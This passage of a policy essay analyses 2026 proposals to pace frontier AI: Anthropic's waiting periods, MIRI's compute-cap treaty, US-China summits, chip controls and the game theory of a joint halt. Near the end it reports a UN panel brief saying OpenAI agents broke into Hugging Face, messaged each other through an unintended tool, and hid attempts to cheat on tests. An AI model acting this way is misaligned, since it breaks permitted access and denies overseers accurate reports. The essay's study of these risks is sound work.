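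### What a waiting period would gain

Amodei's waiting period resembles the one that the AI Futures Project suggested in August, but it would last perhaps 60 to 90 days instead of nine months. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement while allowing the many ordinary ways companies already use AI in their research.

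Anthropic began by experimenting with a shorter wait of 14 days. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, so investors seem not to have expected these measures to cost the company much.

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time each wait would gain. The figures below are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland assumes the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model, and calls this assumption generous.

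| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The gains are small partly because the company continues its research with its previous model during the wait, losing only the extra help the new one would have given. In Lifland's model, the six-week pretraining delay matters even less, pushing back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The company can keep improving its methods during those six weeks and use the improvements in the delayed run.

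The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the 14-day wait was almost worthless. He supposed that Anthropic would train six more generations of Claude before it could no longer stop its AI from taking control. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

Even that is probably too generous to Anthropic, because Häggström assumed for the sake of argument that the company would make no progress during the waits. Lifland's model allows for progress with older systems and gives a delay of only about two weeks before full automation of AI research. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, Häggström's calculation would give 12 to 18 months, compared with two months in Lifland's model. The two calculations have different endpoints, but neither supports the idea that a short wait adds much safety by itself.

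The experiment might still be useful as practice. Anthropic will have to keep its own researchers from using its best model, and evaluators can test whether they can detect violations. Detecting them is harder than checking that a large training run has not taken place, because researchers can use the same model for permitted work. The method has little chance of working between two hostile governments if it fails inside one willing company.

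Häggström's deeper complaint was that Anthropic would not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors did too. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. He favors a policy its supporters call SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness."

Anthropic replied in June that stopping alone would change which company was ahead without creating the wider deliberation the world needs. This is a fair point about the direct effect, but it may underestimate the publicity. A single researcher's resignation reached an enormous audience, and a leading company's decision to stop would reach a larger one. One can only guess whether governments would respond before a competitor took the lead. A company could avoid the dilemma by publicly asking for a binding treaty while it continued to compete. Anthropic's proposals for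 American law are a version of this, though they stop well short of a halt.

### Who would write the rules

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, objected that a few firms would write the rules. Karpf (2026) raised a similar concern in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreeing with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

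The objection is strongest against the second of Amodei's September steps, in which the companies would agree on safety standards and limits to progress. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent such agreements between large competitors, who can use them to protect their position. The state lawmakers who asked the companies for a joint framework were in effect inviting them to write their own rules.

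It is weaker against the November proposals. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Amodei wants Congress to set minimum standards and let states go further in most areas. He also opposes exempting companies from liability just because they have complied with AI legislation. A company that only wanted to protect itself would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. Anthropic would still have an advantage, because it helped choose the methods and has already begun to practice them.

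The objection hardly applies to the MIRI agreement, under which governments would set the limits and companies would have no vote. A low ceiling might even help smaller developers catch up, because the leaders could no longer train larger models than their rivals. But the leaders would keep their existing models, which nobody else could legally match, so Gomez's company might not welcome the agreement either.

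### Four levels of international agreement

Amodei distinguishes four levels of international agreement, each harder to reach than the one before. Governments could ban particular uses of AI, share the testing of models, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, or agree to full pacing or a pause. The MIRI agreement proposes the last of these, although its drafters also suggest some easier steps toward it.

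| Level | What the MIRI agreement requires |
|---|---|
| Banned uses | No general list of banned uses. The suggested first stage includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. |
| Shared testing | American and Chinese inspectors approve and monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Restrictions on research into better general-purpose AI, with no end date. |
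| Full pacing or a pause | No new models above 10²⁴ FLOP unless the technical body grants an exception or the council raises the limit. |

A ban on particular uses is the easiest to agree on because the governments would give up little. In a CBS interview that Shultz describes, Amodei said the United States and China could probably agree not to use AI to make weapons for bioterrorism. Neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons. Such a ban would do almost nothing about the danger that worries MIRI, since a superintelligence that nobody can control would not follow a treaty on permitted uses.

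Shared testing would bring the two sides closer to MIRI's system of inspections. However, Amodei's evaluators would judge whether a model was aligned and whether the company was following its own safety rules, while MIRI's inspectors would mainly check the size and methods of a training run. MIRI's inspectors would need less access to the finished model, but they would see the code and data behind it, which the company may guard just as closely.

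A speed limit on self-improvement would address the same danger as MIRI's research restrictions but would restrict companies far less. A company could use its new model to help develop the next one after 90 days, and its human researchers could keep working in the meantime. The MIRI agreement would ban much of that research for as long as it was in force. A company that secretly broke the waiting period would gain a few months at most, while one that secretly broke the research ban could gain an advantage that grew every year, because its law-abiding competitors would not be progressing.

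Amodei's scale puts full pacing and a pause at the same level, but pacing would depend on judging new models, while a pause would depend mainly on tracking chips. Governments could ban some uses, share tests and agree on a waiting period without compiling a register of chips. They would then reach the hardest level with some trust in each other but without the main tool for verifying a halt. Under MIRI's suggested path, governments would start counting chips in the first stage, which seems wiser if they want to keep the option of a pause.

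No leading developer is known to have commented by name on the 2023 treaty draft, A Narrow Path or the MIRI agreement, though executives and employees wrote so much about pacing in 2026 that such a comment may exist. Anthropic's June report, the text of the employees' letter and the short replies from Altman and Musk mention none of the three. The closest thing to a direct exchange was about R&D compute caps. Amodei favored safety conditions over them on November 30, and Lifland defended the caps the next day.

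## Washington, Beijing and the prospects for a deal

A compute cap would achieve little unless both the United States and China accepted it. Critics of the treaty drafts have often assumed that the two governments would never negotiate over AI. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI at each of their three meetings in 2026. Their governments set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed. Neither side is publicly known to have proposed a limit on training.

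### The American case against slowing down

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom the administration chose to lead its AI talks with China, said on September 8 that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Four days later, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down.

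Trump gave a different reason on September 13, as Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins." He acknowledged that the government could add guardrails, but thought people were warning about things that would not happen. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT."

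Bessent's reason for not stopping would disappear if China agreed to stop and could prove it, but Trump's would remain, because a president who expects the winner to take everything has little reason to stop while he is ahead. The drafters therefore have to persuade Washington both that Beijing would comply and that nobody should want to win the race.

On September 22 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle a technology he called bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the Department of Justice would watch it closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

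The phrase "globalist scheme" fits MIRI's treaty draft for the book, under which other countries could outvote the United States, better than it fits the November 2025 agreement, which gives Washington a veto. A president could present the November agreement as a bargain between two great powers. But no voting rule would make it easier to win support for the agreement's other terms, which would put Chinese inspectors in American data centers and forbid American companies to build better models.

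The administration has restricted AI at home. The Center for American Progress describes a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models that took shape over a few months in 2026. The government kept Anthropic's two newest models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Trump's officials evidently accept some limits on AI, but a treaty would take away their freedom to choose those limits themselves, one model at a time, and to drop them whenever they like.

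### Three summits

The first meeting was Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Afterward, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. American and Chinese officials had met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in 2024, but this would be the first such dialogue under Trump.

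Xi met Trump in Washington in September. On the day of the meeting, Trump wrote online that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is," which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took to mean that he still opposed guardrails. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI remained "always under human control." By the end of the visit, the two countries had agreed to set up the incident channel and to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due by November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

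The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Trump had told the UN that his government would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). The American name is therefore not evidence that the two sides are discussing superintelligence in the sense that the treaty drafters use the word, as in the title of MIRI's paper.

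In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's account repeated the line about human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. He said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but he didn't define the term, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

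Bessent gave the most specific result the next day, when he said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It resembles a promise Xi and President Biden made in November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

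| Meeting | Result on AI | Chip controls at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to start a dialogue between the governments | The United States had eased some controls, including on Nvidia's H200 chip |
| Washington, September | Dialogue on risks and benefits; a channel for AI incidents | China criticized the remaining controls |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails," without details; human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | The United States had tightened controls three days earlier |

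### What China has said

Chinese officials speak more favorably than Trump about international rules for AI. When Xi opened the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up, he said countries should make sure AI was secure and controllable, and expressed some openness to governing it together.

In November Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. Its *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. MIRI worries about the same danger. An essay in a party journal makes it easier for Chinese officials to raise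 the subject, though it does not commit the government to anything.

A government might satisfy "human control" with better safety tests, a shutdown procedure or censorship of what models write, and the phrase doesn't imply a ceiling on training compute. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has noted that Chinese writers define "loss of control" in many different ways. Neither China nor the United States joined a call for binding safety measures that more than 20 national leaders issued before the UN meetings in September.

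A cap would also conflict with Xi's aim of openness, the part of his speech that drew the headlines. Observers took openness to mean models that anyone can download for free. China has made such models central to its AI diplomacy, and it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July, according to Asia Times (2026). MIRI's agreement would stop Chinese companies from releasing better models, so China would have less to offer its partners each year.

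Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post with two principles for discussing AI with the United States, which many observers read as China's conditions. The first was that real security threats should be distinguished from technological competition, and the second was that any rules should bind American companies as effectively as Chinese ones. The post called for outside audits of American companies before Washington asked China to restrict its models.

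MIRI's agreement does well on the second condition, because the same ceiling and inspections would apply in both countries. It does less well on the first, because a ceiling on compute restricts chatbots as much as weapons, and a suspicious Chinese official could see it as a way to preserve the American lead. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already mostly met the second condition, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require audits from 2028. This assessment seems generous, because the federal rules are still secret.

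### Fudan's reply to Anthropic

Chinese scholars have written about a pause, though not about the treaty drafts. Two weeks after Anthropic's June report, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) found the proposal unconvincing. Its five authors work at a center for AI governance in Shanghai.

Much of the commentary is about Anthropic's motives. The company filed for its share offering on June 1, three days before it published the report, and had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Commentators also point out that Anthropic's two limits on military use, which concern mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, mainly protect people in the United States. These are fair reasons to distrust the company, but they are irrelevant to a treaty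 that governments would write and enforce.

The practical objections, which matter more, are that developers can train AI secretly in private data centers, that several generations of models would appear while governments negotiated, and that no agreement could cover thousands of startups, laboratories and open-source projects. The last objection is weak against a compute cap, because very few of those groups could afford a training run near the frontier. The second is stronger, because MIRI's low ceiling allows for a delay of a year or two but not for talks that last a decade.

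Their best evidence is the Pentagon's May 1 announcement of agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run advanced AI on its classified networks. A Chinese negotiator would have to ask how anyone could inspect those systems, and the American side would presumably ask the same about China's.

The commentary concludes that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities, and that a pause resting on companies' agreement ignores how states compete. The first claim is too strong, since the United States and the Soviet Union both gave up a whole class of missiles under a 1987 treaty. The second is really an objection to leaving a pause to companies. The Fudan center's other work is more favorable to talks between governments. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the May summit with making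 the discussion of AI more pragmatic, and another text from the center gave preventing AI risks as an example of a shared issue that may outweigh geopolitical interests.

### Why each side might refuse

The argument that the United States and China could not agree on a halt usually has four steps. Muhammad Amir of Deakin University makes a version of it in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He is responding to the serious proposal, a coordinated slowdown among the few actors at the frontier, rather than a permanent stop to all AI.

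1. The leading country would give up an advantage.
2. The country behind would fear being frozen there.
3. American chip controls have convinced China that the United States wants to hold it back, so China would suspect any new limit of having the same purpose.
4. Neither country could be sure that the other had stopped.

The arms control literature covers the fourth step, which a cap on compute makes somewhat easier because inspectors can count chips. The first two steps partly conflict. IFP estimates that the United States leads China by about eight months in capability and has about ten times as much computing power. MIRI's agreement leaves existing models in use, so the United States would keep its current lead but lose the chance to extend it, which gives China the stronger complaint.

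States have sometimes accepted an inferior position by treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States, and Japan signed because an open race against a richer country would have left it worse off. Japanese resentment of the ratio grew, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave. That precedent suggests that China might sign a treaty that froze it in second place, but might not stay in it for the decades that MIRI has in mind.

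To accept a joint halt, the country that is behind would also have to believe that it was losing. Suppose each government rates winning the AI race at 100 and losing it at 0. A halt is worth 60 to the leader, which keeps the better models, and 40 to its rival. If both agree that the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 80 to the leader and 20 to the rival, so the rival would accept a halt and the leader would refuse. If the rival thinks its own chances are even while the leader's estimate stays the same, racing is worth 50 to the rival, and both would refuse.

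Washington and Beijing may each expect to win, and as long as they do, neither has a selfish reason to stop. Bessent said in November that the Chinese were probably many years behind in making chips. In the summer, according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

### If both governments feared a disaster

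The drafters reply that this leaves out the most important outcome, a superintelligence that nobody can control. Scher argued in his 2025 talk that it would kill the winner of the race too. If so, a government should compare a halt with a race that might end in disaster for everyone.

The table uses the same invented numbers to show how much this changes. It gives the risk of disaster above which each country would prefer the halt, assuming the country that is behind thinks it has an even chance of winning. It also gives the risk above which each country would keep the agreement even if it could break it undetected and be sure of winning.

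| | Disaster rated at 0, the same as losing | Disaster rated at −900 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader prefers the halt to an open race | 25% | 2% |
| Country behind prefers the halt | 20% | 1% |
| Leader would not cheat | 40% | 4% |
| Country behind would not cheat | 60% | 6% |

If leaders think a disaster would be much worse than losing to their rival, even a small risk of one makes the halt attractive. The 10 percent that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts would be above every figure in the right-hand column. If leaders think losing would be just as bad, the risk has to be very large before they prefer a halt. Leaders have to fear disaster more to be deterred from cheating than from racing, especially in the country that is behind, which has more to gain. A government might also think its own secret project is safer because it would not have to rush.

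The drafters' logic is therefore sound, but it depends on what a few officials believe. Trump told the UN that the people predicting that AI would kill everyone had earlier predicted the same of global warming. Someone who holds that view puts the risk near zero, so the original race still describes their situation. Xi has not said publicly how large he thinks the danger is, though Qiushi's essay suggests that people near the top of the Party take it seriously.

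Each government also tends to see the danger in the other's AI. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that an American lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party probably feels in control of its own AI companies and fears that an American one will rush out a model nobody can control. The think tank sees a selfish reason for China to negotiate, since a rogue AI that spread chaos across the country could threaten the Party's rule. That fear gives Beijing a good reason to want limits on OpenAI and Anthropic, but much less reason to accept limits on Chinese companies unless it has to do so in exchange.

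Still, arms control has often worked on those terms, with each side restraining itself in order to restrain the other. Beliefs can also change, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University has said that showing honestly what American researchers are observing is a huge way to influence China. The Center for American Progress suggested that the United States open the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and let Chinese officials ask questions. This would take little effort and would test the drafters' claim better than more written argument could.

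Amir does not expect fear to be enough to sustain a pause. Amir argues that states will keep only promises that benefit them whatever their rivals do, and that a pause is not one of them. This assumes that the country that continues gains an advantage. If it would instead lose control of its own AI, stopping is in its interest even if its rival carries on, and a pause becomes the kind of promise Amir expects to last. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a country that continues could control its AI, and only partly about trust.

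### Chips as an obstacle and as a bargaining tool

The third step of the argument is the easiest to observe. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Chinese commentators had predicted further controls before the September talks. According to Asia Times, they thought the controls would only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency.

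Amir thinks this has happened before. After the United States restricted advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC began making 7-nanometer processors for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone within a year. But making phone processors is much less demanding than making enough AI chips to fill a data center. IFP estimates that controls on chipmaking equipment have given the United States a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI computing power. The controls seem to have slowed China considerably without stopping it.

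China narrows that gap to about tenfold by using American technology. IFP lists four routes:

- licensed purchases of chips such as the H200
- smuggling
- chips that foundries such as TSMC may be making for Chinese front companies
- computing power rented abroad

The White House says Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, then the best Chinese model, on Nvidia chips in Thailand. Chinese developers also distill American models. IFP cites an industry estimate that preventing this could add about seven months to the American lead.

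This dependence undermines Bessent's argument against pausing. If the United States stopped, China might well carry on, but probably more slowly, because it would soon have no stronger American models to copy and Washington could cut off much of its computing power. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to Nvidia chips abroad.

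They would not slow down forever. IFP thinks training compute may be getting at least ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the computing power could train today's leading models about a year from now. A short American pause would therefore be less dangerous than Bessent implied, but China would eventually take the lead if the pause were long and it did not join.

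IFP wants to tighten the controls, partly to gain leverage in later talks. It estimates that stricter rules on chips and equipment could raise the American advantage in computing power to well over a hundredfold and, together with measures against copying and theft, might extend the lead to more than two years. American companies could then spend more of their computing power on safety without being overtaken.

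This makes sense for a country that intends to slow down by itself. But it has a drawback as preparation for a treaty, because a two-year lead would make Washington more confident of winning and give Beijing more reason to fear that a treaty would keep it behind. Controls also help in a negotiation only if the United States is willing to relax them in return for something. After Shenzhen, Bessent treated the two subjects as separate, saying the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

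The two governments have made at least one exchange of this kind. In the months around the May summit, the United States eased some controls on AI chips and China suspended its export controls on rare earths until November, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. But the new Board of Trade appears to leave advanced semiconductors and AI "outside the room," according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. MIRI's agreement offers a larger trade than either government has discussed publicly, because only members could buy certain chipmaking equipment. China would give up training frontier models and gain access to machines it now struggles to get. American officials who spent years keeping those machines out of China would hate the idea, but access to them may be the most valuable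 thing they have to offer.

The offer will lose value over time. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, the United States will have less to trade. Inspectors would also find it harder to count China's chips, because American suppliers' sales records would no longer show where they went. This is a better argument for negotiating a cap early than for loosening or tightening the controls.

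### Talks about risk and talks about a cap

The events of 2026 showed that the United States and China are willing to talk about AI, but they provide very little evidence about whether either would accept a cap. Governments can discuss risk without giving anything up, and a channel for communicating about incidents helps both sides even if they keep racing. A cap would require each government to make its companies limit their training compute and to let the other government verify compliance.

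The incident channel resembles the secure channels in the second stage of MIRI's six-stage path, but neither Washington nor Beijing has announced the chip tracking that the first stage calls for, or any advance notice of major training runs. So far they have taken only steps that require no information about each other's data centers.

Instead of a pause, Amir recommends human control over lethal decisions and crisis communication between the major powers. Trump and Xi agreed to roughly these two restraints, which supports the view that states start with promises they would want to keep anyway. Such promises don't change much for the same reason. A ban on fully autonomous attacks may also be less self-enforcing than Amir suggests, because a military can react faster if it removes the human from the decision.

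The Center for American Progress did not expect a treaty either, but it wanted the September talks to deal directly with the speed of AI development. It proposed five results. The governments announced one of them, an emergency channel. They also scheduled further talks, as the think tank had proposed, but on risks and benefits in general rather than on pacing. They published no shared definition of a genuine security threat and no commitment to release research on alignment and control. In September they issued two national texts instead of the joint presidential statement on loss of control that the think tank had wanted.

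The research commitment would have been the easiest of these to keep. The think tank argues that the United States might benefit from publishing its safety methods even if China published nothing, because safer Chinese models would be good for Americans too. Whether companies would agree to publish is less clear, since such methods can also have commercial value.

IFP had a more technical agenda for the same dialogue. It wanted the two countries to develop common guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research and to start discussing which verification tools each would use. Common guidelines are plausible, since American and Chinese companies both signed a set of voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. The discussions of verification would do more for a cap, because officials could study inspection methods together without promising to limit anything, and could build on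 that work if they later became frightened.

Predictions about the leaders were cautious. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose full title adds that they shouldn't be counted out either, appeared ten days before the Washington summit. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought significant cooperation unlikely before a major incident. The Hugging Face intrusion helped to put AI on the agenda but was evidently not major enough to bring about that cooperation.

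Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, import duties and the future of the tariff truce remain unresolved after Shenzhen.

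## Influence on parliaments, summits and the United Nations

The US and Chinese governments have the final decision on a compute cap, but a draft treaty could have influence elsewhere first. A senator might copy one of its clauses into a bill, or a small country might present it at the UN. In 2026 officials in many places talked about controlling AI, and some of their statements resemble the drafts. That resemblance alone is poor evidence of influence, because people who worry about the same danger tend to suggest similar remedies.

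### Grades of evidence

Evidence that a draft influenced a government comes in four grades, listed here from strongest to weakest.

1. Citation: an official text names the draft.
2. Adoption: an official text contains a provision that appears in the draft and hardly anywhere else.
3. Contact: an official says they read the draft or asked for one.
4. Resemblance: an official text or speech merely points the same way.

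Recognizing adoption of a draft treaty's provisions requires knowing which ones are distinctive. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored hardware and its pair of thresholds at 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are distinctive, and if either appeared in a bill, it would be hard to call that a coincidence. An international agency with inspectors is not distinctive, since people have proposed one for almost every dangerous technology. Training compute thresholds and licensing are not distinctive either, because both ideas predate the treaty drafts. President Biden's executive order set a compute threshold shortly before the first draft appeared, and Sam Altman had already suggested licensing to the US Senate in May 2023.

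Officials' silence about the draft treaties doesn't prove much, since they often use an outside group's work without naming it. Governments do sometimes take up a treaty that campaigners wrote. In 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists and disarmament advocates published a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, and Costa Rica had the UN circulate it as an official document. Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted a revised version ten years later. In a 2017 vote, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, though it is a different and much shorter text and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The ban came twenty years after the model convention, which is a long time by the standards of AI, but the first step, getting one friendly government to submit the text, took only months.

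### Congress and Westminster

The only direct evidence of contact comes from MIRI. According to the If Anyone Builds It website, members of the House and the Senate asked MIRI what specific legislative proposals would help, and the book's draft treaty is one of its answers. The website does not say which members asked, how many there were, or what they did with the draft.

The claim is plausible, because congressional offices often ask advocates for proposals. But it is better evidence of Congress's influence on MIRI than of the reverse, since the members asked before the draft was written. They also asked for legislation, and MIRI produced a treaty, which the House does not vote on and the Senate can approve only after a president has negotiated it. MIRI admits that it had much more to suggest on ambitious measures than on ones that could pass today, so a member who wanted a bill to introduce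 the following month would have received little they could use.

Congress could enact parts of MIRI's plan without a treaty. For example, it could require the chip tracking in the plan's first stage, whatever China did.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would stop developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP unless they took part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. The senators share MIRI's concern about superintelligence, and their bill also uses a compute threshold, but the resemblance may mean little. The threshold is the one Biden used, a hundred times MIRI's ceiling, and the bill would require testing above it rather than a ban.

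In Britain, ControlAI, a small group, has concentrated on winning support from individual members of Parliament. In December 2025 it said that more than 100 members of the two houses had backed its campaign, so many legislators have at least heard the case for A Narrow Path's concerns. The statement they backed asks for less than the plan does. It calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems, which the Labour Party made in its June 2024 manifesto, some months before A Narrow Path came out. A member could sign the statement without having read the plan or wanting a compute cap, a licensing system or a treaty.

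The treaty idea has also reached general readers. In June 2026 Persuasion, the online magazine that carries Francis Fukuyama's American Purpose, published an article arguing for such a treaty. Readers of political essays are a wider audience than the forum users who argued over the 2023 draft, and some work in government. But a magazine article falls below even the lowest grade of evidence for influence on a government.

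### What the AI summits agreed

The international AI summits that Britain started in 2023 would have been a natural place for governments to discuss a limit on training. The first took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, too early for a treaty draft published that month to affect it. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to study the risks together but did not set a limit on training.

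The summit in Seoul in May 2024 came closest to a cap on training compute. Sixteen AI companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Because the promise covers development, a company might in principle have to abandon a training run. But each company chooses its own level and judges for itself whether a model has reached it. The draft treaties set their caps in FLOP so that nobody would have to trust a developer's judgment.

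The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 dealt mainly with access to AI and its effects on work and the environment, and the United States and Britain still declined to sign it. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported later that year that the British, Korean and French summits had produced only non-binding pledges. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first after MIRI published its agreement. Its hosts mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling on new models.

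Over these meetings, discussion shifted from the danger of advanced AI toward its benefits, while the draft treaties grew longer and stricter. Governments returned to discussing the danger only in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The scientific panel's warning

MIRI's *Summary* responds to the objection that governments lack the political will for a treaty. It says that political will is often missing until it suddenly appears, and that an alarming crisis or near miss is one thing that could change governments' minds. The Hugging Face intrusion was a near miss by most people's standards. The UN General Assembly met two months after the public learned of it, so the meeting was a fair early test of whether a scare would move governments toward a cap.

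On September 21, as leaders gathered in New York, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, on the intrusion. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve as individuals and do not need the UN's approval for their findings. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that permit it. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair and one of the most cited researchers in AI, said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

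Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a reprinted UN News article, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files using an internal tool that OpenAI had not meant for communication between them. It adds that the agents concealed attempts to cheat on the tests they were taking.

The panel thought the most obvious lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety rules and hide what they are doing. Safeguards designed today may not work if agents learn to understand them and plan around them, and the panel concluded that the traditional approach was "unravelling." It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

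This supports the drafters' main premise, that nobody yet knows how to control a much more capable system, more than it supports their remedy. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI had already trained, and MIRI's agreement would let people keep using such models. A cap might prevent a more dangerous next generation, but it would not fix the behavior of existing models. The panel also wrote that the problem is not only one of speed, which counts against the hope that slowing down will be enough by itself.

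The panel's mandate is to produce reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, so it could not have recommended a cap even if all 40 members had wanted one. The absence of a compute limit from its findings therefore does not show whether the members support one.

### One declaration with two descriptions

In "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models," 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. News reports from that Monday seem to describe this one document as two separate government statements.

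The description with 22 countries comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the group behind the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. FLI's president responded to the week's events in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Four days later, its policy director referred to the declaration by title in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) and linked to the Finnish president's website. The text there, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has the same date and contains the sentence about human control. In *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), the Norwegian broadcaster NRK also describes a single initiative, launched by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, with Finland's president,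 Alexander Stubb.

The number 22 is probably a count of signatures. Stubb and his prime minister both signed for Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, so the original signers would represent 20 countries and the Commission. They left the Call open for others to join. When the Dutch government published it a day later, it had the support of 21 countries and the Commission, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

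The signatories come from every inhabited continent except South America and include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

### What the Call asks for

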